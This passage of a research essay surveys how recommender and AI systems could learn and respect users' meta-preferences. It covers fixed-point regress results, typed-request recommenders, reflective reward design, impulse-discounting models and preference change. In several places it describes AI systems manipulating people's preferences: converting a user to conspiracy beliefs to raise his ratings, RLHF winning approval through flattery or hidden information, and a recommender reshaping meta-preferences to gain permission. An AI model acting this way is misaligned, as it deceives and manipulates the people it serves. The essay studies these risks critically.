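The theorist works through all these levels when building the model, so the person doesn't have to. The person chooses what looks best to them, and that choice may be a serious mistake. Lipman's proof doesn't show how to find the complete set, and no procedure in the set can resolve the uncertainty about itself. The proof also takes as given how the options look to the person. The app's designers can't do that, because they are trying to find out how things look to the woman.

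Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, considers someone who is unsure which theory of decision-making is correct, unsure how to act on that uncertainty, and so on at each higher level. Suppose they can choose between a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 and an option that is certainly worth 1/3. They are 50% confident in a theory that values the gamble at its average, 1/2, and 50% confident in a more cautious theory that values it at 1/4, the midpoint between the average and the worst case.

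They then apply the same two theories to their uncertainty between 1/2 and 1/4. This gives 3/8 and 5/16, and the next level gives 11/32 and 21/64. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each time, and both values approach 1/3, so the gamble is exactly as good as the certain option. A short proof can show this, but someone who stopped after a few levels wouldn't discover it, because at every finite level one theory still favours the gamble and the other favours the certain option.

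Trammell's result needs stronger conditions than Lipman's. The person must be considering only finitely many theories, all of which measure value on the same scale and give an answer in every case. Small changes in a theory's inputs must produce only small changes in its output, and the correct theory must be the same at every level. When a theory's inputs are conflicting values, its output must lie strictly between the highest and the lowest. With transfinite levels, Trammell can drop the requirements about small changes and about having the same correct theory at every level, but still needs the output to lie strictly between the conflicting values.

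An uncompromising theory can determine the result even when a person gives it very little weight. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The person is 99% confident that gambles should be valued by their average outcome and 1% confident that they should be valued by their worst. The averaging theory gives 0.99 at the first level and about 0.98 at the second. By the hundredth it gives about 0.37, and it keeps falling towards zero. The gamble eventually ranks below an option that is certainly worth 0.0001, which seems absurd. If the person also gives some weight to a theory that values gambles by their best outcome, the theories' values never converge. Trammell admits to being unable to rule out such theories completely.

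People's views about how software should interpret them are often uncompromising in this way. One user may insist that only their explicit instructions count, and another that nobody should believe anything they say about themselves. If the woman held both views in different moods, adding more levels of preference wouldn't reconcile them. Her views also may not share a common scale. And they are preferences, whereas Trammell's theorem concerns degrees of belief about which theory is correct.

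Tarsney (2024) argues in *Metanormative regress* that the regress forces us to accept at least one norm that applies to everyone, whatever they believe about norms. The app's designers similarly need at least one rule for interpreting the woman's preferences that applies whether or not she chose it.

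## How can a learning system ask for meta-preferences and use them?

Suppose the app's designers adopt the rule that an instruction about how to interpret someone means what most people would take it to mean. The woman's request can then change what the app infers. Say the app is estimating whether she values celebrity videos, starting from a probability of 0.5. Its model gives her a 0.8 probability of clicking on such a video if she values them and 0.4 if she doesn't. Each click doubles the odds that she values them, so three clicks multiply the odds by 8 and raise the probability to 0.89.

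All three clicks came after eleven at night. If her request means that late clicks carry no evidence, the probability stays at 0.5. If it means that they count at half strength, each click multiplies the odds by √2 instead of 2, and the probability rises to 0.74. Now suppose she also skips two celebrity videos by day, and that the app thinks a skip is three times as likely if she doesn't value them:

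| How the app treats late clicks | After three late clicks | After two daytime skips as well |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them in full | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Counts them at half strength | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Ignores them | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The app could instead treat her request as one more piece of evidence about her tastes, for example by dividing the odds by 4. The probability would then fall from 0.89 to 0.67, but two more late clicks would bring it back to 0.89.

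Designers could have two reasons for ignoring the late clicks. They might think she clicks on celebrity videos at midnight whether or not she values them, so her request has given them better information. Or they might ignore the clicks because she asked them to. These reasons lead to different decisions if the late clicks turn out to predict very well what she says she values at lunch. Designers who only wanted accuracy would start counting the clicks again, while those respecting her wish would keep ignoring them, or tell her what they had found and ask whether she had changed her mind.

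### Rules in the user's own words

Perhaps the most obvious way to collect such wishes is to let people type them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add typed requests to an ordinary recommender, which already scores each item by how likely the user is to click on it, like it or comment on it. Their system adds a second score for how well the item fits the request:

total score = engagement score + w × fit with the request

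A language model could judge the fit, but consulting one about every item for every request would take too much computation. The researchers therefore had one judge 220,000 simulated examples and trained a much more efficient program to imitate it. Users can ask for a lasting rule, such as no war films, or a conditional one, such as no political content after 8pm. The number w sets how much a user's words count relative to their habits. Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform could let users set w themselves and so express a procedural meta-preference.

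The researchers tested the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus typed requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated the version with requests higher for control (5.4 against 4.4), satisfaction (5.7 against 4.9) and how easily they could express what they wanted (6.2 against 3.2). They reported about the same effort with both.

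The participants were a small group of film enthusiasts. The gain probably came from better information, since someone who types "movies like Dune" tells the system more than someone who ticks "science fiction". The researchers fixed w in advance, so the study doesn't show how much weight people would want their words to have.

The formula also has no obvious place for the woman's request, because she wants to change what the app learns from, while a typed request changes what it shows. Suppose she types a request for more about books. A comedy clip scores 0.7 for engagement and 0.1 for fit, and a talk about a novel scores 0.3 and 0.9. If w is 0.6, the talk ranks higher, with a total of 0.84 to the clip's 0.76. After two weeks of late-night viewing, the clip's engagement score rises to 0.9 and its total to 0.96, so it ranks above the talk even though she hasn't withdrawn her typed request.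 She could raise w, but she might have to keep raising it.

*Compass* (2026) describes a system for short-video feeds that tries to prevent this kind of drift. It prompts users to write down and refine reflective preferences while they scroll. A central page collects these preferences, and users can adjust how strongly the system supports each one. Clicks can gradually pull the feed away from these preferences, so the system keeps realigning it with them.

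Users of *Compass* don't have to watch for mismatches themselves, but they have to accept occasional prompts while they are trying to relax. Because the prompts arrive while users are scrolling, the woman might write her "reflective" preferences at midnight. If she trusts her judgment more in the morning, she would need a way to tell the system to ask her then.

### Talking it over

People often can't state a rule until they have seen some cases. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses a language model to help people work one out. In their first study, 21 people at a Canadian university decided what counted as respectful behaviour in a simple computer game, where a blue character collects apples from orchards that belong to it and three others.

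The system groups many examples of the character's behaviour by similarity and shows the user a typical one from each group. The user explains in writing whether the behaviour is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on, suggests others they might consider, and asks what they think. Users who change their minds can revise their earlier answers. Next, the system asks about the example it is least sure about. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour as respectful or disrespectful.

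Participants relied on very different features. One cared only about whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. Participants also labelled 50 examples themselves, and the researchers compared the system's judgments with those labels. The system scored 68% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A version with a language model and written explanations but no reflective conversation scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged what a driverless car should do when every option would harm someone. The system scored 65%, and the version without the conversation scored 53%.

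More ordinary methods did better in the second study. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels scored 79%, compared with 59% in the first study, and one trained on everyone's labels scored 77%, compared with 48%. The conversation therefore seems most useful when people disagree a lot and the system has few examples of each person's judgments. It also takes up the user's time, averaging 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second.

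In principle, a conversation like this could express almost any meta-preference. If the app asked the woman whether she liked short videos for their humour or their length, she could reply that she only watches them when she can't sleep and that they shouldn't count. A language model would probably understand her answer. But the researchers asked about respect and road accidents, not about how the system should interpret people, so nobody knows how well the system would follow such a reply.

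It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reflection. People who had the conversation wrote more about their reasons than they would have in the simpler version, and a language model might have judged more accurately just because it had more text. A comparison group that wrote as much without any prompts to reconsider could test this. Some participants also changed their definition of respect after the system suggested new features, so the system was partly predicting opinions it had helped to form.

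### What a choice of feedback gives away

People also reveal something about what they want by how they choose to give feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan call this choice a meta-choice. In their simulation, a robot heads for a goal near some lava, and a person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction would send the robot through the lava. If the person switches it off, the robot can infer that they would rather it miss the goal than cross lava. In another layout, correcting the path is the better choice, and the person's decision not to switch the robot off is evidence that they want it to reach the goal.

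Jeon and colleagues also apply the Boltzmann model to the person's choice between kinds of feedback. Suppose switching the robot off is worth 0 to the person, and a correction that leads through lava is worth −1 if they mind lava and 1 if they don't. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each possibility. β₀ measures how carefully the person picks the kind of feedback. If β₀ is 1, their choice to switch the robot off instead of correcting it raises the probability that they mind lava to 0.73. The probability rises to 0.95 if β₀ is 3 and stays at 0.5 if β₀ is 0.

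The designer has to guess β₀, and a wrong guess can make the robot's beliefs much less accurate and its decisions worse. This happened when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random but the robot assumed they had picked it carefully. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise dropping that assumption for people who choose feedback poorly.

Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use the controls recommenders already have, and that these controls often don't work. An app that treated every unused control as a deliberate choice not to use it would therefore often be wrong.

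Jeon and colleagues also let the robot decide which kind of feedback to ask for, by estimating which would be most informative. In their simulations, the robot did best when it asked for demonstrations first and then comparisons between two options. A designer can also factor the person's time into the robot's choice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) has since applied their scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions. The scheme helps a machine work out what each kind of feedback implies about the reward, but the machine would need a further model to work out why someone chose one kind over another.

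Learning from meta-choices requires no extra effort from the user, but it doesn't let them express a meta-preference. The robot treats the choice of feedback as more evidence about lava and goals. Someone might use the off switch because they don't want the robot to learn from how they move its arm, and the robot would misread this as a strong opinion about its path. The method could therefore work against people's wishes about how the robot learns, since it extracts information they may not have meant to give.

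### Telling impulse from considered use

Other researchers try to discount impulsive behaviour without asking anyone to write rules. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn what people react to. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that such behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires. Both arguments would support the woman's wish, but a designer still has to decide which behaviour to trust instead.

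*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking at whether people come back. It assumes that a visit makes further visits more likely for a while, and that this effect has an impulsive part and a useful part. The impulsive part depends on how "moreish" the items were and fades quickly, while the useful part fades slowly. At the fading rates used in most of its experiments, the impulsive part falls to about 2% of its original size after one unit of time, and the useful part to 37%.

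Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data about someone's visits would determine both parts, provided that the parts fade at different rates and some other conditions hold. One of those conditions is that what the app shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before. The result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, because Agarwal and colleagues assume, rather than learn from the data, that the part that fades more slowly shows what the person values.

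The researchers say their model doesn't cover long-term addiction. The woman has gone back to her comedy clips most nights for months, so the model might well conclude that they are useful to her. So far the researchers have tested it only on artificial data. One experiment used about a million visits by a single simulated user. A real person making ten visits a day would take 280 years to produce that much data. The researchers suggest that a platform could instead combine data from people who behave alike.

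Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, rely on ratings as well as choices. They give each item a value for enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and another for temptation. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but the model assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings. Suppose it makes up a quarter of the score when the woman chooses and three quarters when she rates:

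| | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing | Score when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Talk about a novel | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

She picks the clip but gives the talk a higher rating. If the app has both scores and the weight of enrichment in each, it can calculate the first two columns.

Recommending only the most enriching items doesn't necessarily help, because people may ignore them. One of the researchers kept a DVD of the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months, returned it unwatched, and then saw the film on a 15-hour flight. Their recommender therefore considers how likely the person is to choose an item and what they would otherwise do. Suppose a film has an enrichment score of 0.9 and a 20% chance of being chosen, and a documentary has a score of 0.5 and a 70% chance. If the alternative is scrolling through another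 app, with a score of 0.1, recommending the film gives an average score of 0.26 and recommending the documentary gives 0.38, so the recommender suggests the documentary. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with a score of 1, the averages are 0.98 for the film and 0.65 for the documentary. The recommender would then suggest the film because the student will probably turn it down and go back to work.

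Many students might welcome this, but others would object to an app that deliberately offered them something they were unlikely to watch. The recommender doesn't ask users which they would prefer. It did better than systems that used only clicks or only ratings, both in simulations and in a test that combined real film ratings with simulated clicks. But the simulated users followed the model's assumptions, so these tests can't show whether real people behave that way.

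*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assumes instead that people decide rationally whether to engage with a recommendation but impulsively how long to continue. On that model, the woman's decision to start a clip is good evidence of what she wants, but the next forty minutes of watching are not. On Anwar's model, even her decision to start is partly due to temptation. For Agarwal, the most important evidence is whether she keeps coming back over the long run.

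The user may know which of these describes her best, or at least which she would like the app to assume, but none of the three models includes that question. She has to do little, at most give some ratings and perhaps answer a short survey about what she does away from the app. Any improvement comes from combining this extra information with the designers' opinion about which behaviour counts, and a user who thinks her impulses show what she wants more accurately than her ratings do has no way to say so.

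In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think this kind of problem affects any attempt to repair preference data, including with meta-preferences. Such data mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and someone has to bring in an outside judgment about what to remove. They add that these repairs can exclude distorted preferences but don't show what people care about. They would rather represent values directly, together with the reasons for them.

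They are right that the outside judgment remains, but a rule for following the woman's instructions is a smaller assumption than a theory of which behaviour is impulsive. She may also want only an exclusion.

### Teaching people to fit the model

The methods so far adjust the system to the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead teach people to give feedback in the way the system already assumes they do.

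In their main game, a player drives a vehicle to a goal worth 50 points. Each move costs 1 point and each coin earns 1. People compare short stretches of driving. One common assumption is that they add up the points within each stretch. Another is that they judge by regret, meaning how far the driving falls short of the best possible decisions. Suppose one vehicle collects two coins in three moves but drives away from the goal, while another drives three squares towards it. The first has the better total, −1 against −3, but it now needs six more moves than the second to reach the goal, so someone who judges by regret would prefer the second.

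The researchers tried three ways of influencing people's answers. Displaying each stretch's points or regret moved people's answers clearly towards the corresponding assumption. Teaching people to calculate and use one of these numbers also worked. Changing the wording of the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people measurably towards adding up points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. The groups in the teaching and wording experiments had only nine or ten people each.

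Machines usually learned better reward functions from the changed answers. One exception was the group who took lessons in adding up points and then judged the same game. Their answers fitted the assumption much better, but the machine learned less useful rewards from them. When people took the lessons and then judged a different game, only the lessons in adding up points still changed their answers. The researchers suspect that the regret lessons were so demanding that people were tired by then.

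Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in a game where the researchers tell everyone what each coin is worth. It is less certain when people judge a chatbot's answers, because they may be forming their opinions as they go. Someone who practises judging only immediate outcomes might start to care less about later ones. (How to limit a system's influence on what people want is a separate problem.)

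The method doesn't let people express any meta-preference, since the designer chooses the assumption and people learn to follow it. It helps by giving the system clearer information, which takes the user time and concentration. Someone with wishes about the procedure might still value the lessons, because they teach people how the system will interpret them. The woman could make better use of the app if she knew that it treated a finished video as a sign of approval. Once told, she could also object to that assumption, but training her to finish only the videos she approves of makes her do the designers' work.

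Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers for different assumptions, since each set can contain information the others lack. For example, an app could ask the woman on some days which video she enjoyed more, and on other days which one she was more glad to have watched. If the answers differed, it could show her both sets and ask which to use.

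## What if the system changes the preferences it is meant to respect?

If the app's designers regularly asked the woman which videos she was glad to have watched, they might change her preferences as well as learn about them. If she says every week that a talk about a novel was worth her time, she may come to see herself as a person who likes such talks. The designers would then be measuring a taste that their questions had helped to form.

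### Asking, advising and recommending

People may work out their own preferences much as they work out other people's, by observing behavior and then explaining it. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly switched two jams after a taste test. Participants then justified a choice they hadn't made.

In the classic experiments on this effect, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that this design has a serious flaw, which Chen and Risen first pointed out. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may slightly prefer one of two items that they rated the same. They will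 then tend to choose that item, and may rate it higher the second time even if choosing changed nothing. According to later research that Kanwal and Tran review, choosing changes preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. The woman's opinion of talks she has never heard is probably weak or uncertain too.

Talking to an AI system can shift people's priorities even when the system takes no side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Afterwards, those who had talked to an AI system gave personal interests, such as advancement, more priority relative to social ones than the readers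 did. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, but it had almost vanished by the next task.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI system, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Talking to an AI system for five minutes made people more willing to choose one in future, even if they had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI system shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

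Recommendations can also have effects that persist after they stop. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid nearly 5,000 users of the social network X to spend about seven weeks on either its recommended feed or a chronological one. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to recommendations were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities. Switching the recommendations off had no comparable effect in the other direction. One reason may be that the recommendations had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow afterwards. (The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in how easily a feed could influence them.)

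### Changes people want

A designer might try to prevent a system from influencing preferences at all. Recommenders are especially worrying because their task is to predict what people will choose, which is easier if people become more predictable. Ashton and Franklin discuss several technical remedies. One is to serve people according to the preferences they would have had had they never used the system. Another is to penalise a recommender for changes in taste that random recommendations wouldn't have caused.

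Ashton and Franklin object that these remedies also block changes people would welcome. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would benefit him, while preserving his dislike would leave him stuck with it. Analysing what caused the change can't distinguish this benefit from manipulation, because the app causes the change in both cases. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system needs information about his meta-preferences.

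Franklin and colleagues make a similar argument about nudges. People who design nudges often defend them by saying that they influence behaviour without removing any options. But behaviour also shapes preferences, so a nudge that changes what someone buys may also change what they like. Franklin and colleagues distinguish acceptable changes from manipulation partly by asking what preferences a person wants to have and how the person wants them to form. The woman might want to love novels and still object if the app achieved this with images too brief for her to notice, because she couldn't correctly understand why her taste had changed. She would have no such complaint if she grew to love novels through a book group she had joined.

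Some people object to influence from AI systems more generally. In the survey that Coelho and Hale analysed, 18% opposed AI that tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or distrusted its biases. Someone could hold this view and still ask for help changing a habit.

Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a person and ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's contents. A viewer can picture a violent scene fairly well, but the woman may struggle to imagine no longer caring about novels. Her wish also needn't settle the matter, since Franklin and colleagues, like Armstrong, think that a strong object-level preference can outweigh a weak meta-preference.

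### Which self's rating counts?

Micah Carroll and four colleagues give a formal account of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model of a machine's decisions, called a Markov decision process, has a state of the world, actions that change it, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything about the person that affects how they judge what happens. An action can then change the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. The reward is written

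R_θ(s, a, s′)

which is how the person, when in state θ, would rate action a and its effect on the world. The original person can therefore rate what happens to the changed one, and the other way round.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories each day or leave him alone. Bob initially rates a day of conspiracy theories at −100 and a day without them at 10. After one day of them, he becomes a believer and rates each further day of them at 100. Suppose the system maximizes the total of Bob's daily ratings, using the rating he holds at the time. Over two days, leaving him alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three days, leaving him alone scores 30 and converting him scores 100, so a system that plans three days ahead will convert him.

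Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two selves and an irreversible change between them. A system that counts ratings this way and plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the changed self's average rating would be higher than the original self's best possible average.

Common training methods already favour the preferences of different moments. Under some simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues link each choice to a particular danger:

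| Training method | Whose rating counts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders trained on long-run engagement | Each self rates its own moment | Making people easier to please |
| Recommenders trained only on the next click | The present self, with no planning ahead | Clickbait that costs trust later |
| RLHF, where people judge answers afterwards | The later self rates everything | Winning approval through flattery or hidden information |
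| Learning a reward function once, then optimising it | The earliest self rates everything | Holding people to preferences they might outgrow |
| Methods that correct for people's biases | An ideal self that the designers choose | Choosing the wrong ideal |

Relying on a person's earliest preferences to remove any reason for influence can harm that person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he rated every day at −10.

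Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea, which Bob's case may suggest, that the original self deserves more trust than the one the system has produced. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would side with the original Bob and the changed Diana. No formula that uses only the ratings and the effects of each action could give both answers, because these are exactly the same in the two cases.

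Knowing why a preference changed may help to separate such cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgments shift over time. If the later judgments come from thinking over all the information, an AI system should probably follow them, for example by giving recent answers more weight. If the judgments only fluctuate, the system should use a method that tolerates noise. A list of the judgments and their dates may not show which has happened.

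### No worse than being left alone

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that doesn't require choosing between selves. A policy is acceptable only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as leaving the person alone. If several policies pass, the system should choose one where any switch that makes things better for one self would make them worse for another.

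Suppose the app could fill the woman's evenings with videos until she lost interest in reading. It could also play one clip and then suggest a talk about a novel. Her original self and the self who has lost interest might rate the options like this:

| What the app does | Original self | Changed self |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 6 | 6 |
| Influences her to give up reading | 2 | 9 |
| Plays one clip, then suggests a talk | 7 | 8 |

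If the app used only the rating she would give afterward, it would influence her, because she would then rate that at 9. The cautious rule forbids this because, beforehand, she rates being influenced at 2 and being left alone at 6. The rule allows the clip followed by a talk. Without that option, the app would have to leave her alone.

The rule compares each self's ratings only with that self's other ratings, so the designers don't need to know whether a 9 from the changed woman means as much as a 9 from the original one. They would need to know that if they added the ratings up.

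Kanwal and Tran think this rule would probably recommend inaction too often. The rule does require the app to act when at least one self would gain and none would lose, but such cases may be rare. Diana's trainer could never nudge her, because her tired self would object. The rule also counts every self the system could produce, so the app would have to respect the objections of a person who existed only as a possible result of its own manipulation. For example, if the app could turn the woman into someone who found talks about novels pretentious and rated the third option at 5, that option would fail too.

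It is also hard to define leaving someone alone. A feed has to show something, and a chronological feed is one possible baseline. But the experiment on X suggests that removing recommendations doesn't return people to where they would have been without them. For someone who has used the app for years, the designers would have to decide whether the baseline is her present feed, no feed, or the life she might have had if she had never installed it.

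Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to record what people think about being influenced. They suggest that a reward function could also rate the change from one self to another. Diana could then tell her trainer on Sunday that she wants it to push her when she is tired, and Bob could say that he never wants anyone to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The two cases would no longer be mathematically identical, because the model would include Diana's and Bob's meta-preferences.

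### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran take up the idea of using meta-preferences. They model a person as having several layers of preference, from passing wants to goals, identity and abstract values, and treat beliefs separately. They also distinguish what an algorithm does from the design around it. For example, the app's algorithm picks the next clip, but its designers chose to have the clip start automatically.

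The system tries to increase the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the person's layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a set level |
| Reflective endorsement | The person as they are at the end isn't too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close enough to what they would have been under some baseline |
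| Epistemic integrity | The person's factual errors about things that shape their preferences aren't expected to grow |
| Empowerment | When the system is unsure what the person wants, it keeps their options open |

Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, but the limits are rules that designers impose, which is different from asking the woman how she wants the app to influence her. She might care a lot about one limit and not at all about another. Kanwal and Tran say that these five aren't the only correct choice, and they leave open how to measure most of the quantities and where to set the levels.

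A system can easily satisfy reflective endorsement by changing what the person wants. In the example above, the woman who has lost interest in reading rates what happened at 9 and would rate the alternatives at 8 and 6, so she has no complaint. If the app had left her alone, she would have rated the result at 6 and might have wished it had suggested a talk. Manipulating her therefore does better on this test than leaving her alone.

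Some evidence suggests that approval is a weak check in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which someone handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. This doesn't show that the model had changed what those users valued, and Sharma and colleagues note that some people may really want to defer to it. But other users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and one said "it wasn't me".

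Waiting before asking for approval would help with influence that wears off, such as the effect Rahman and colleagues found, which had nearly gone by the next task. Waiting would help less with the effect on X, where people kept following the accounts the recommendations had led them to. If the app had slowly removed the woman's interest in reading, she might be just as content a year later.

Inner coherence has a different weakness. The app can improve it equally well by changing either of the woman's conflicting preferences. Suppose she would pick a clip over a talk 90% of the time going by her passing wants, but 20% of the time going by her idea of herself as a reader. The app could help her want clips less, lowering the first figure to 30%, or persuade her that she was never much of a reader, raising the second to 80%. Either change shrinks the gap from 70 points to 10.

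Kanwal and Tran's example suggests that they would like such conflicts resolved in favor of the deeper commitment. In it, someone who works long hours to support their family, and so neglects them, should revise the goal of earning more. But their formula measures only the size of the conflict. A rule that always favored the deeper layer would also be risky, since a helper could make Huckleberry Finn more coherent by removing his sympathy for Jim. Some conflicts may be worth living with, too. A doctor who loves both her work and her children could be less torn if she cared less about either.

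The other limits would prevent some of this. Epistemic integrity would stop the app from lying to the woman about how much she used to read, but it might not stop the app from truthfully telling her every night that most people who plan to read more give up.

Bounded influence would catch many large changes whatever their cause, but Ashton and Franklin's objection applies to it again. Suppose the designers score her interest in reading from 0 to 10 and allow a difference of at most 1 from the baseline at any time. This part of the formula restricts how far her interest can be from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as restricting the speed of change. If her interest would have stayed at 5 without the app, the app could never help her reach 8, even over ten years and at her request. The formula also compares average outcomes, so a policy with an equal chance of raising her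 interest by 4 or lowering it by 4 would count as having no influence.

If the designers let her meta-preferences relax the limit, the app could change those first. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender might change someone's meta-preferences and then change their other preferences with full permission. The app might show the woman a month of cheerful videos about accepting yourself as you are, and then ask whether she still minds watching so many clips. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, since passing a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy.

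The designers could protect her by using only the wishes she recorded before she installed the app. But meta-preferences can also change for good reasons. A serious illness may change how someone wants to live, and an app that relied on their old wishes would keep acting on preferences they no longer have.

### "Change my mind if the argument is good"

Armstrong's note *Conditional meta-preferences* gives examples such as wanting to accept a philosophical position if someone makes a very convincing argument for it, or wanting to give up a cause if acting on it leads to disasters. Conditions like these could permit some changes in advance without permitting all of them.

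They could also stop a system from treating every change of mind as a change in what someone fundamentally wants. Armstrong compares "I love chocolate" with "I love delicious things", said by someone who finds chocolate delicious. If the manufacturer ruins the recipe, the first preference disappears but the second remains.

A system could check the condition about disasters, at least roughly, because it concerns events outside the person. The condition about a convincing argument is harder to check. If "convincing" means that the argument convinces the person, any successful persuasion meets the condition, including the kind they were trying to rule out. If it means that the argument should convince them, somebody has to judge whether it should, and an AI system that is trying to persuade them is a poor choice for that role.

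Requiring true premises and sound reasoning would exclude lies and fallacies, but a system could still sway someone by choosing which sound arguments to present. Suppose there are five good reasons for the woman to give up on reading and five equally good reasons to persist. She starts out undecided, and each reason multiplies the odds of the choice it supports by 1.5. If the app gives her only the five reasons for giving up, her confidence that she should give up rises from 50% to 88%. If it gives her all ten, her confidence stays at 50%.

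She could ask the app always to present both sides. That would be sensible, but the AI systems in Rahman's experiment shifted people's priorities even though they had no side to argue for. A system's output can still emphasize some considerations over others, and one side can be more persuasive even when both are the same length.

Some people's conditions for changing their minds would also make them easier to manipulate. Armstrong describes someone who wants to keep believing something even against strong evidence, but to abandon it if most of their friends do. A feed could trigger that change by showing them only the friends who had abandoned the belief. A designer who replaced the condition with one about evidence would probably make the person's beliefs more accurate, but would also override their sincere view about whom to trust.

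It is easier to check how an argument takes place than how good it is. The woman could ask the app to discuss her reading only when she brings it up, to tell her what it is trying to persuade her of, and to wait a week before acting on any change of mind. A bad argument could still meet these conditions, but she would have time to discuss it with a friend, and a passing shift like the one in Rahman's experiment would probably wear off before the week was up.

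## Who decides how different people's preferences are combined?

The woman can set the terms on which an app may try to change her mind, because it is her mind. She has less authority when she and her son use the app to pick something to watch together. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gives an example of two people rating five options from 0 to 10. Suppose these are the woman's and her son's ratings of five videos:

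| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Son | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If the app picks the video with the highest total rating, it plays C, which the woman would hate. If it picks the video whose lower rating is highest, it plays D, which neither of them loves. Both rules are well established in group recommenders, and the ratings don't show which one is right. The woman might argue for the second rule because she thinks nobody should have to watch a video they rate at 1, or only because it gets her D.

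In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) distinguish views about the rule from views about the outcome, and allow for mixtures of the two. In one example, a person wants a conference to choose its best paper by counting first choices, "unless my paper wins, in which case the rule doesn't matter". Only a view about the rule itself is a procedural meta-preference, but people who care only about the outcome can use the same arguments as people who care about the rule.

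### Rules that choose themselves

People who disagree about the rule could vote on it, but they would need a rule for that vote too. One test of a rule is whether it would win a vote held under that same rule. This is the group version of the fixed point for one person. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) calls such a rule self-selective. The test assumes that people know what each rule would lead to and rank the rules by those outcomes.

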